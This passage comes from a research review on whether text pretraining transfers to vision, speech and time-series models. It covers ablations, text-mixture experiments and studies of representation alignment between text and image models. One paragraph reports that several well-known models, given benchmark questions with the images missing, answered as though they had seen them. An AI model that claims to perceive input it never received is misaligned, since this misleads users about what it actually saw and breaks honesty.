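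This classifier scored 35.0 per cent on photographs in 100 categories without bridge training, 49.1 per cent after bridge training from random weights and 56.3 per cent after bridge training from GPT-2's weights. Luo and Shen emphasise the total gain of 21.3 points, but only 7.2 of those come from starting with GPT-2's weights rather than random ones. They also used GPT-2 weights in a system that finds objects in photographs, whose standard accuracy score rose from 36.2 to 38.3.

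It is uncertain how much of this is due to language. Luo and Shen used the same training settings for all the models, so a learning rate that suits one starting point better could still affect the comparison, as it did for Lu and colleagues. Bridge training helped in all nine combinations of settings that Luo and Shen tested, but those tests did not isolate the effect of text. They also compared GPT-2 with Chronos-T5, a model trained on numerical time series. Although they describe the language-trained start as better, Chronos-T5 had the higher test accuracy with correct labels on two of three image collections, 79.7 per cent against 76.2 and 88.2 against 87.1. The two models also differ in design, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to training data alone, but training on any kind of ordered data may provide some of the benefit.

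Training on images is still the better way to get a good vision model. In another test on the same 100 categories, Luo and Shen's method scored 33.4 per cent, slightly ahead of three methods that learn from unlabelled images with the same network and training budget. But DINO, an established method of that kind, scored 62.2 per cent with a network and training procedure designed for vision.

### Speech

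Speech should be an easier case, because it contains the same language as text. *Textually Pretrained Speech Language Models* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts sounds instead of words. An encoder trained on speech turns each 40 milliseconds of audio into one of 500 sound codes, so an average word takes about 12 codes. The method, TWIST, starts from a text model such as OPT or LLaMA, replaces its table of word embeddings with a new table for the codes and keeps the other weights. The whole network then trains on recordings, without transcripts.

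Starting from a text-trained model made learning speech much more efficient. At all three model sizes tested, it took only a tenth of the speech data to match or beat a model that started from random weights and trained on all the data. A model with about 350 million weights reached the same prediction error in a quarter of the training steps. Starting from an image-generating model was substantially worse than starting from random weights, so the benefit depended on the kind of earlier training.

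The models learned to predict sounds efficiently but gained little understanding of what the sounds mean. Hassid and colleagues played them short stories with two possible endings and checked which ending each model assigned a higher probability. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, assigned the right ending the higher probability 55.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 79.9 per cent for people. It scored 76.4 per cent when the wrong ending came from an unrelated story, so it could often follow the topic. Hassid and colleagues reported no major transfer of knowledge about meaning from the text model.

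*Align-SLM* (2024) builds on TWIST by applying reinforcement learning to its finished models, with feedback from another AI system. By October 2026, *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) still described models trained only on speech, including those that started from a text model, as limited on tasks that depend on linguistic content, and it proposed using text explicitly during speech training. Starting from a text model's weights evidently does not give a speech model ready access to what the text model had learned.

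### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as hourly electricity use. Forecasting one resembles predicting text because both involve continuing a sequence. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced OneFitsAll, which uses almost the same method as Lu and colleagues. It cuts the series into patches, passes them through GPT-2 with the attention and feedforward layers frozen, and trains a final layer to turn the output into a forecast. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (2026) still includes a version with six GPT-2 layers among its baselines.

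In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed the language model from OneFitsAll and two similar systems, Time-LLM and CALF. In one version, the patches went straight to the final layer. In two others, a single small attention layer or transformer block replaced the language model. They left the rest of each system unchanged and retrained it.

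Across 13 datasets and two measures of error, at least one of the three simpler versions beat Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. These counts favor the simpler versions, which had three chances to win each comparison. Deleting GPT-2 from OneFitsAll lowered the error in 13 comparisons, raised it in 11 and left it the same in two. A component with tens of millions of weights should improve the results more often than it worsens them. Time-LLM also took 3,003 minutes to train on one weather dataset, while its simpler versions took about two minutes.

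Tan and colleagues ran three further tests for a hidden benefit from text. They replaced CALF's language-trained weights with random ones, and the forecasts were about as good. They shuffled the order of the measurements, which should most harm a system that has learned to use order, and performance fell no more in the versions with a language model than in the others. They also cut the training data to a tenth, because earlier learning should matter most when data is scarce, and again found no clear advantage. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the forecasting models were using skills learned from text, although Tan and colleagues expect language models to be useful for tasks that combine measurements with written information.

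Research in 2026 has reopened part of the question. *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that the method of connecting the numbers to the language model matters a great deal. In over 90 per cent of tasks, converting the series beforehand into a form similar to word embeddings worked better than training the encoder and language model together. Training on data from many sources also beat training on a single dataset in over 70 per cent of tasks of a familiar kind. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed and cautions that removing a language model is a fair test only if the encoder, data preparation and tuning effort stay the same. Tan and colleagues kept the other components, which meets much of that standard.

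The clearest recent sign of a benefit is faster learning. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) compares Qwen3-0.6B, a small text-trained model, with an identical network started from random weights, and finds that the text-trained one learns forecasting faster. The proposed explanation is that language training gives the network internal patterns for following change through a sequence, so training on numbers only has to adjust them. On this account, the model doesn't need to understand what the numbers refer to. Such a model might learn to forecast the LessWrong commenter's seismograph readings sooner, but that alone wouldn't enable it to explain in words what they contain.

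## Which kinds of text build visual ability

Experiments with a finished language model such as GPT-J can show that its training on text helps with images, but not which text was responsible. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead trained more than a hundred language models from scratch on different collections of text, then used the same method to teach each one to use images.

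### One kind of text at a time

Their standard model had 3 billion weights and trained on 30 billion tokens of text. The researchers then added an encoder, MetaCLIP, which had learned from captioned images much as CLIP did. A projector trained on a million captioned images while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen. Supervised fine-tuning followed, on 2 million examples with images and 1.5 million with text only. Finally, each model took 16 public tests in four groups:

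- *General*: everyday questions about what a picture shows (4 tests)
- *Knowledge*: science and maths problems, often with diagrams (4 tests)
- *Text and charts*: reading words and graphs in images (3 tests)
- *Vision-centric*: counting, depth, spatial arrangement and visual puzzles (5 tests)

Every model trained on about three million image-text pairs before it was tested, so the results can't show zero-shot transfer, but they can show whether some kinds of text give a learning advantage. *Learning to See Before Seeing* first stated in its abstract that text-trained models could in some cases perform visual tasks without ever having seen an image. The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference narrowed this claim to "symbolic visual generation tasks", such as writing code that draws a scene.

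The study also tests only one order of training, text first and then images. Later sections cover a 2026 study by the same group that trains on both together, and experiments that add more text once a model can already interpret images.

In one series, Han and colleagues varied model size from 340 million to 13 billion weights and web text from zero to 100 billion tokens. Larger models and more text generally helped, but average accuracy ranged only from about 27 to about 35 per cent, even including models with no text pretraining. Image training and lucky guesses must account for most of the score, and text for a few points. Performance on reading text and charts depended much more on model size than on the amount of pretraining text.

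The researchers next trained 16 models of the standard size, each on a single kind of text. Code gave the highest average, 32.1 per cent, followed by writing about the arts (32.0), food (31.5) and general web pages (31.3). Maths and academic papers tied at 31.1, and biology came last with 29.8. On the vision-centric tests, the models trained on code, maths, academic papers, arts and food did best, all scoring above 42 per cent. Han and colleagues concluded that text full of reasoning and text that describes the visible world both help.

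The ranking fits that conclusion only loosely. Computer science scored 30.3, behind philosophy and law at 30.7. Literature scored 30.5, even though it has far more visual description than code does. Small differences in rank mean little, because the best and worst models were 2.3 points apart and there was only one model for each kind of text.

### Mixing reasoning with description

Real collections mix several kinds of writing, so the researchers sorted text by content instead of source. They pooled about 300 billion tokens and had a language model label each 1,024-token passage as reasoning (in code, maths or science), visual (naming visible things, describing their properties or saying where they are), both or neither. The model labelled 97.3 per cent of code passages as reasoning and 3.7 per cent as visual. For literature, the figures were 9.1 and 33.5 per cent.

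For each category, they trained models on text that contained 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of that category. Accuracy rose until reasoning text made up about 75 per cent of the total, then levelled off. A little visual text was important, but adding more soon stopped helping.

A finer search varied both shares at once. The table gives average accuracy on the 16 tests, in per cent:

| Reasoning text | 5% visual text | 10% visual text | 15% visual text |
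|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.7 | 31.3 | 31.8 |
| 55% | 30.9 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| 60% | 31.9 | 32.4 | **32.7** |
| 65% | 32.0 | 32.2 | 32.5 |
| 70% | 31.9 | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| 75% | 31.6 | 31.5 | 32.4 |
| 80% | 31.5 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| 85% | 31.2 | 31.6 | 31.8 |

Six more blends, with 20 to 30 per cent visual text, scored between 31.4 and 32.5. Han and colleagues recommend about 60 per cent reasoning and 15 per cent visual text, which scored 32.7, but a blend with 70 per cent reasoning did about as well. In the middle column, the score rises by 0.9 points between 75 and 80 per cent reasoning, then falls by 0.8 at the next step. Nothing about the text would explain these changes, so chance can probably move a single result by nearly a point.

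The researchers used one random seed throughout, so they did not measure this kind of variation. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) gives a rough idea of its size. In that work, repeating the image training of a 7-billion-weight system with three seeds gave standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points, even with the examples in the same order each time. An average over 16 tests should vary less than a single test, but repeating the text pretraining as well could add variation. The broad pattern in the table is more believable than the exact peak, because the left and right columns both rise and then fall fairly smoothly.

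Han and colleagues then looked for a practical mixture of text from six sources. The mixture that worked best for language was half web pages, with 20 per cent each of literature and code. Their "balanced" mixture, meant to prepare a model for images, cuts literature to 2 per cent and raises code to 35 per cent and maths to 10 per cent. Reasoning text rises from 33.1 to 52.0 per cent of the total, while text about visible things falls from 21.7 to 14.8 per cent.

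The change raised average accuracy on images from 32.4 to 33.3 per cent and lowered accuracy on language tests from 53.0 to 52.7. The gain on images is probably real, though small. A difference of 0.9 points between two single runs could easily be luck, but the researchers trained 11 models in all, with steadily more reasoning text. Among the 55 pairs of models, the one with more reasoning text scored higher on images 49 times, lower four times and the same twice, and luck would rarely produce such a steady rise. The gain may not be due to reasoning in general, because the series replaces nearly all the literature and much of the web text, mainly with code and maths.

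### Is there a perception part and a reasoning part?

Han and colleagues argue that what a model gains from text has two parts. One is for *perception*, or taking in what an image shows, and the other is for *reasoning* about it. They began by comparing how 105 of their models ranked on the four groups of tests:

| Rank correlation | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|
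| General | −0.03 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Knowledge | | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Text and charts | | | 0.07 |

Models that did well on general questions tended to do well at reading text and charts, which the researchers take as a sign of perception. Scores on knowledge and vision-centric tests were also correlated, which they take as a sign of reasoning. The other correlations were close to zero.

These links are weak. Squaring 0.37 gives 0.14, so a model's rank on general questions accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in its rank on text and charts, and for 0.33 the figure is 11 per cent. Correlations near zero also do not prove that two abilities are separate, because the models differ by only a few points and random variation could hide a link. The group names are debatable too, since counting objects and judging depth fall under reasoning here, though many people would call them perception.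 The researchers describe the division as a simplification.

Better evidence comes from repeating the reasoning-text experiment with DINOv2 and MAE, two encoders that had learned from images without captions. With these and the original encoder, more reasoning text improved the knowledge and vision-centric scores in much the same way. The effect on general questions and on text and charts varied by encoder. The knowledge and vision-centric gains therefore don't depend on using an encoder that has learned from captions.

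They also removed examples from the image training. A vision-language model had sorted the 5 million examples with images into 1.8 million for perception, 0.6 million for reasoning and 2.6 million others. The table shows how much of its original score the system lost without each kind, according to Han and colleagues:

| Examples removed | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
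| All perception | 4.7% | 1.4% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| All reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |

The researchers conclude that perception depends more on image training and reasoning more on text. The first row fits this conclusion, since the largest losses are in text and charts and in general questions. But removing the reasoning examples, shown in the second row, also caused the largest loss in text and charts and the smallest in knowledge, which doesn't fit. They also removed three times as many perception examples as reasoning examples. The sorting prompt defined perception as "visual speculation or interpretation" and put most standard visual questions under "others", so the labels may not match the abilities.

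Han and colleagues built the Multi-Level Existence Bench to measure perception with as little reasoning as possible. A model must pick which of four things appears in a picture, and the 1,861 pictures are grouped by how much of the image that thing fills. Of the 16 models each trained on a single kind of text, the one trained on web pages scored highest, at 29.8 per cent, and the one trained on computer science text scored lowest, at 27.0 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 83 per cent.

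The researchers suggest that varied text helps perception, especially of smaller objects, because web pages mention so many things. But the maths model was only half a point behind at 29.3, and the two tied at 30.7 on small objects. Given the number of questions, each overall score has a margin of error of about two points either way. Both models also scored close to chance, so their results provide little evidence about where perception comes from.

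Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, also found signs of a split between perception and reasoning, using a different method. They merged the weights of vision-language models with those of language models, which transferred reasoning ability without further training. They found perception mostly in the early layers and reasoning mostly in the middle and late ones. This supports a distinction between the two skills inside a trained model, but doesn't show which text taught the model either one.

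### The trillion-token run

Han and colleagues tested their recipe at a larger scale by training two models with 7 billion weights, each on a trillion tokens. One used the language mixture and the other the balanced one, and both then had fuller image training. The researchers also tried adding a "blind" stage before the usual fine-tuning, in which the model practised the questions and answers without the images. Scores are in per cent:

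| | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centric | All 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language mixture | 46.92 | 28.35 | 21.49 | 46.31 | 37.32 |
| Balanced mixture | 49.59 | 29.02 | 23.63 | 46.59 | 38.64 |
| Language mixture, blind stage first | 48.16 | 30.30 | 20.77 | 47.01 | 38.20 |
| Balanced mixture, blind stage first | 50.90 | 31.25 | 22.60 | 47.32 | 39.56 |

Without the blind stage, the balanced mixture scored 1.32 points higher, so its small advantage remained at the larger scale. However, the pattern of gains doesn't fit the proposed split. If reasoning text mainly builds visual reasoning, the knowledge and vision-centric scores should have improved most, but they rose by only 0.67 and 0.28 points. Scores rose by 2.67 points on general questions and 2.14 on text and charts, and these two "perception" groups account for about four-fifths of the overall gain.

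The balanced model also overtook the other on language tests after about 600 billion tokens, finishing with 65.5 per cent against 64.7. Its lead on images could therefore come from being a better language model in general, rather than from any special preparation for vision.

A better language model doesn't always make a better vision-language model, though. *Back to the Barn with LLAMAs* (Horawalavithana, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) compares three generations of Meta's Llama, each given the same starting encoder and image training. From the first generation to the third, accuracy on questions about everyday scenes rose from 61.8 to 65.6 per cent, but on illustrated science questions it fell from 71.8 to 68.4. Scores for written descriptions of geological images barely changed, from 78.5 to 77.8. Asked for the coordinates of the place shown, the first two generations scored zero because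 they wrote the names of cities and states instead, while the third scored 76.5. Newer language models may help partly by answering in the right form.

The geological descriptions support the view that perception depends mainly on the encoder, but *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger language models also improved the sorting of images into closely related categories. All the models answered in the correct format, so the stronger ones probably did better because they had learned more about the options. To name what is in a picture, a model needs information about how the possible answers differ, and it can learn some of that from text.

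### Answering without looking

The blind stage raised overall scores by about 0.9 points, two-thirds as much as changing the text mixture did. Han and colleagues think it lets a model learn the form of the task first and focus on the images later. But it also teaches the model to answer from the words alone. Knowledge scores rose by about two points, while scores on text and charts, where the answer usually has to come from the image, fell by 0.7 and 1.0 points.

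In any comparison of text mixtures, a model trained on more science text might just be better at guessing the answer to a science question about a diagram. A blind control like that of Lee and colleagues would separate better guessing from better use of images. Han and colleagues don't report such a control for their mixtures, so the size of the visual benefit is uncertain.

The researchers advise against making the blind stage standard practice, because a model should notice when an image is missing. To show the problem, they asked well-known models two questions from their benchmark without the images. One asked whether the image showed a striped wall, a person's arm, a purple triangle or a building. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wall, GPT-5 the arm and OpenAI's o3 the building, while Claude Sonnet 4 replied that no image was attached. On the other question, Claude Opus 4.1 described an urban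 street with buildings and trees. These examples show that strong models of 2025 sometimes claimed to see an image that wasn't there, though two questions are too few to show how often this happens.

Expectations learned from text can also override what an image shows. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of a boy who had written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what the boy wrote, most models gave the correct answer to the sum, 114. They also found that models could answer over 15 per cent of the questions in existing tests of this problem without any image.

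They therefore built a test from 4,500 pictures of unusual but possible scenes and asked each model every question with and without the picture. When a model's answer without the picture was wrong, they counted how often it gave the same answer after seeing the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer 26 per cent of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL did so 63 per cent of the time with 3 billion weights and 37 per cent with 72 billion. Knowledge from text can mislead a model about unusual pictures, even though it can help with ordinary ones.

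### Why code might help with pictures

Han and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned from text applies directly to images. To test this, they asked models to explain their answers to visual questions and had another language model judge the explanations. When the training text went from containing no code reasoning to containing only code reasoning, the share of explanations judged logically sound rose from 4.5 to 9.5 per cent, and the explanations became more than six times as long. The researchers acknowledge that some of the extra length may be a style picked up from code.

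They also hypothesise that code and maths resemble images in structure, since all have parts within parts. If so, training on such text should make a language model group captions more like the way an image encoder groups the matching pictures. For each caption and picture, the researchers compared the 20 nearest neighbours in the two models and found that about one in 20 was the same. The overlap generally grew as the share of reasoning text in training rose to 75 per cent, but the total change was only about a fortieth of a neighbour, which is too little to explain much.

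Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, tested the value of structure more directly by using data with no meaning. Before training a vision network on photographs, they trained it to fill in missing closing brackets in sequences such as "([])". This step took 1 per cent of the training budget and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent, a gain the researchers equate to having 28 per cent of the photographs.

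Brackets contain no facts about the visible world and no arguments, so the network can only have gained a better starting point for learning. Setting its initial weights to imitate a pattern found in trained networks, with no extra data, gave 78.7 per cent, about two-thirds of the gain from brackets. Code is also full of nested brackets, and some of its benefit for vision may likewise have nothing to do with what the code is about.

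## Whether text models and image models represent things alike

GPT-J's ability to name some animals from BEiT's output is easier to explain if the text model and the image model had already arranged their representations of animals in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that text models and image models generally converge on one way of representing the world as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only from their shadows on a wall. Text and images correspond to the shadows, and the events that produce them correspond to the real objects.

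### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues expect convergence partly because large models must perform many tasks, and far fewer internal representations work well enough for thousands of tasks than for one. A larger network is also more likely to be capable of the best representation. Training tends to produce simple solutions, which leaves less room for two large networks to differ.

They also prove convergence for a simplified world, a series of events in which each event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. With enough data, the similarity of its embeddings for two observations $a$ and $b$ becomes

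$$\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

The left side multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results. $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together, and $c$ is a constant. If $a$ and $b$ each have a probability of 1 per cent, they would occur together 0.01 per cent of the time by chance. If they occur together 0.05 per cent of the time, the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is 1.61. Each picture has exactly one matching sentence, so these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, and both kinds of model learn the same similarities.

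Real captions don't meet this condition. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no description conveys everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. The proof also doesn't cover next-token prediction, although Huh and colleagues cite evidence that models trained that way learn similar statistics.

Colours give the idea some support. The researchers counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours using only those counts. This arrangement roughly matched both human colour perception and the arrangement of 20 colour words in a language model.

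### Counting shared neighbours

Nobody can compare two models' embeddings number by number, because the lists may differ in length and the same position means different things in each. Researchers instead measure *representation alignment*, or how far two models agree on which items are similar to which. Huh and colleagues give images to one model and their captions to another, then find the $k$ nearest neighbours of each item in both. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* of item $i$ is the fraction that the two sets share:

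$$m_i=\frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

The score for the two models is the average over all items. Suppose there are five captioned photographs and $k$ is 2. The image model groups them more by scenery and the text model more by animal:

| Item | Nearest two images | Nearest two captions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | empty beach, dog in snow | dog in snow, cat on a sofa | 0.5 |
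| Dog in snow | snowy mountain, dog on a beach | dog on a beach, cat on a sofa | 0.5 |
| Cat on a sofa | dog on a beach, dog in snow | dog on a beach, dog in snow | 1 |
| Empty beach | dog on a beach, snowy mountain | snowy mountain, dog on a beach | 1 |
| Snowy mountain | dog in snow, empty beach | empty beach, dog in snow | 1 |

The average is 0.8, but random choices of neighbours would score 0.5 on average because each item has only four possible neighbours. With $n$ items, the score expected from chance is $k/(n-1)$.

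In the original study, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and set $k$ to 10. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher with the image models, and more detailed captions raised the scores further. The highest score was 0.16, which means the two models shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. With 1,023 other items to choose from, chance would give about 0.1. The researchers left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with large differences still to explain.

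### Which similarities survive a proper baseline

Chance can raise these scores in less obvious ways. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. An encoder with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 comparisons, and the highest score will look good even if the models have nothing in common. Larger models tend to have more layers, which alone can raise their scores. Longer embeddings also inflate some measures.

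Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the images no longer go with their own captions, and finding the highest score across layers again. They repeat this many times and take as the threshold $\tau$ a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

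$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

With a threshold of 0.02, for example, a score of 0.16 becomes 0.14/0.98, or 0.143.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the original Wikipedia data. One of their measures, CKA, compares the similarities between all the items, including distant ones. Calibration lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the original hypothesis. Two models can have matching neighbours without having the same overall layout, although a perfect match in layout would imply matching neighbours.

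*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on the numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global score that also ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all 1,024 items, then counts the links the two networks share. After calibration, this score rose with model ability much as the neighbour score did, and across the 204 pairs the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

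The researchers then gave less credit for shared links whose lengths differed. At one setting, a shared link counted for only 0.39 if its length differed by 10 per cent between the models. The local score fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the global score to 35 per cent. At stricter settings, the upward trend with ability also flattened. This suggests that, both locally and globally, the models agree much more on which items belong together than on how far apart they are.

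### Larger collections and newer models

All these results come from 1,024 items, so few that a picture's "nearest neighbour" may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept those items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With $k$ at 10, the score for an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of models for the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

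When looking for the closest match to a captioned photograph of a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection. In a large collection, the image model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption that mentions the same make, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

The score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is below one in a million for a collection of that size. The test is also much stricter, because ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of the original collection but only 0.00007 per cent of the larger one. When Koepke and colleagues kept $k$ at 1 per cent of the collection, the score stayed stable. They conclude that text and image models share a coarse arrangement, such as placing cars near other cars, but not a fine one. On this view, the "local" neighbourhoods of Gröger and colleagues are not very local, because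 each covers about 1 per cent of the data.

The researchers also checked whether newer language models continued the trend. They didn't when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The line fitted to the original models predicted the newer models' alignment scores worse than assuming the same score for all of them. The trend partly continued when the researchers measured ability by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text or how they scored on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

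Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are often short and describe little of the image. They compared 21 language models on several collections, again with 1,024 items and ten neighbours. The correlation between a model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its alignment with an image encoder was 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for DOCCI, a collection with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut the DOCCI captions to about a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. For a third collection, with short synthetic captions, the correlation was 0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

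With only 21 models, the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 is uncertain too. The trend also depends on the ability measured. With the DOCCI captions, the correlation was 0.73 for science questions but not significant for GSM8K, a test of arithmetic word problems. Facts about animals or materials probably have more to do with pictures than arithmetic does.

Good captions also raised the scores themselves. Separately trained image and text models scored above 0.3 on two collections, higher than CLIP's jointly trained encoders. Two models for the same modality scored about 0.5. So a text model and an image model can have much in common without being trained together, though less than two image models do.

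Koepke and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Herbst and colleagues. Comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 measures coarse agreement, which is the kind that persists in large collections. The evidence supports coarse agreement that tends to grow with a model's general knowledge, at least when the captions describe the images well, but it doesn't show that models are approaching a single shared representation.

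Some philosophical critics doubt that these scores could ever show that. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations between models can't establish what a representation is about. If a pattern in a network appears for dogs and also for wolves in poor light, it might represent dogs, with occasional errors, or anything that looks like a dog. Finding the same pattern in a second network wouldn't show which is right. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different modalities share structure but argues that the Platonic interpretation is unmotivated. One of its objections is that the distribution of events in the world is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The formula from Huh and colleagues partly answers this objection by specifying the similarities that models would share, but it applies only to their simplified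 world.

### Differences that come from the data

If text and images contain different information, larger models may never remove the difference. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues looked for such differences in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with several captions each. Two city photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions, about red double-decker buses and a building with a spire, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two other photographs had a similarity of −0.06, though their captions, about small birds on branches, had a similarity of 0.97. The typical gap between image similarity and caption similarity was about 0.17, roughly three times the gap between two image models or two text models.

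They also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". In a model's embeddings, an analogy holds if the difference between the first two concepts equals the difference between the other two. Any linear formula $T$ keeps such an equation true:

$$v_A-v_B=v_C-v_D\quad\Rightarrow\quad Tv_A-Tv_B=Tv_C-Tv_D$$

If an analogy holds in text but not in images, no linear formula can exactly convert a text model's representations of all four concepts into an image model's. Gideoni and colleagues collected photographs for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. Text models ranked the right answer among the top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, and image models less than 45 per cent. The researchers conclude that the mismatch comes from the data and should persist at any scale.

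This is a good argument against exact convergence, but an approximate formula can still be useful. Gideoni and colleagues accept that partial alignment is likely. Many of the analogies also involve countries and cities, which are hard to capture in a few photographs. Missing information may be only part of the explanation. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet and found that extra detail stopped improving agreement between text and image models at 100 to 250 words, when it was still well below the agreement between two image models. They think the two kinds of model organise the same details differently.

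In their results, though, the disagreement isn't only in fine detail. When ordering all the photographs by similarity, text and image models agreed 51 to 58 per cent as much as image models agreed with each other. Within single categories, where only fine differences remain, the figure was 77 to 85 per cent.

### Matching text and images without any pairs

If the two arrangements are similar enough, it should be possible to match them without any captioned images. In the earlier colour example, similarities alone were enough to match "blue" to its paint sample, but not "red" or "orange" to theirs. With thousands of items, there are many more similarities to use.

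An earlier method by Yacobi, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data*, came close, using 10,000 unpaired items and about 100 pairs. In October 2026, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, removed the pairs altogether. Their method, GeoWarP, starts with one set of image embeddings and another of caption embeddings:

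1. It sorts each set into 30 clusters.
2. It matches image clusters with caption clusters so that the similarities among the clusters agree as well as possible. It repeats these two steps on random samples and averages the results.
3. It uses the result to guess a caption for each image, then finds the rotation that brings the guessed pairs closest together.
4. It guesses the pairs again with the rotation in place, and repeats this 100 times.

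The researchers tested 21 combinations of image and language models on COCO. For each image, they ranked all the captions by closeness and recorded how far down the list the right one was, from 0 for the top to 1 for the bottom. Random matching would give 0.5. GeoWarP averaged 0.154, and CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, scored 0.0006. In a list of 1,000 captions, about 154 would rank above the right one with GeoWarP, and usually none would with CLIP.

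The match was good enough for rough classification. GeoWarP moved each photograph's embedding into the language model's space, where the nearest category name served as the answer:

| Collection | Task | Average accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best answer among 10 categories | 47.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Right answer in top five of 100 | 30.1% | 5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Right answer in top five of 100 | 26.5% | 5% |

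GeoWarP doesn't need captions and images from the same collection. Using captions from another collection raised the retrieval error only from 0.154 to 0.236, so the method wasn't just recovering pairs hidden in the data. A few real pairs still help a great deal. In tests with up to 1,000 added pairs for one combination of models, GeoWarP beat every rival at every number of pairs. Most rivals needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none, and the method of Yacobi and colleagues never matched it.

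These results weaken Bender and Koller's claim about unconnected text and photographs, because a program can work out some of the connection from the data. But that connection is coarse. When Schnaus and colleagues used it to generate pictures from captions, the pictures often had the right kind of scene and object but lacked details. Counting the jumping dogs would probably require a finer connection.

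The data also favoured the method, because people had written the captions to describe everyday photographs. Much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible. Schnaus and colleagues found that matching worked best when the two sets of embeddings had similar structure, but the usual ways to measure that similarity require known pairs. Someone who tried to match the LessWrong commenter's seismograph readings to a library of books might get a convincing but meaningless result and have no reliable way to tell.

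### Why a similar arrangement is not enough

Even a perfect alignment score would not let a text model use an image encoder's output. Suppose each model represents three things with two numbers:

| | Text model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Wolf | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Bus | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

In both models, the cosine similarity is 0.8 for dog and wolf, −0.6 for dog and bus, and 0 for wolf and bus. But the image model's list for a wolf is the text model's list for a bus, so the text model would treat the wolf as a bus if it received the image model's output directly. Rotating the image model's lists by a quarter turn fixes this, and a projector can learn such a rotation from captioned images. Alignment scores ignore rotation, so they can show that a simple conversion might exist, but they don't provide it.

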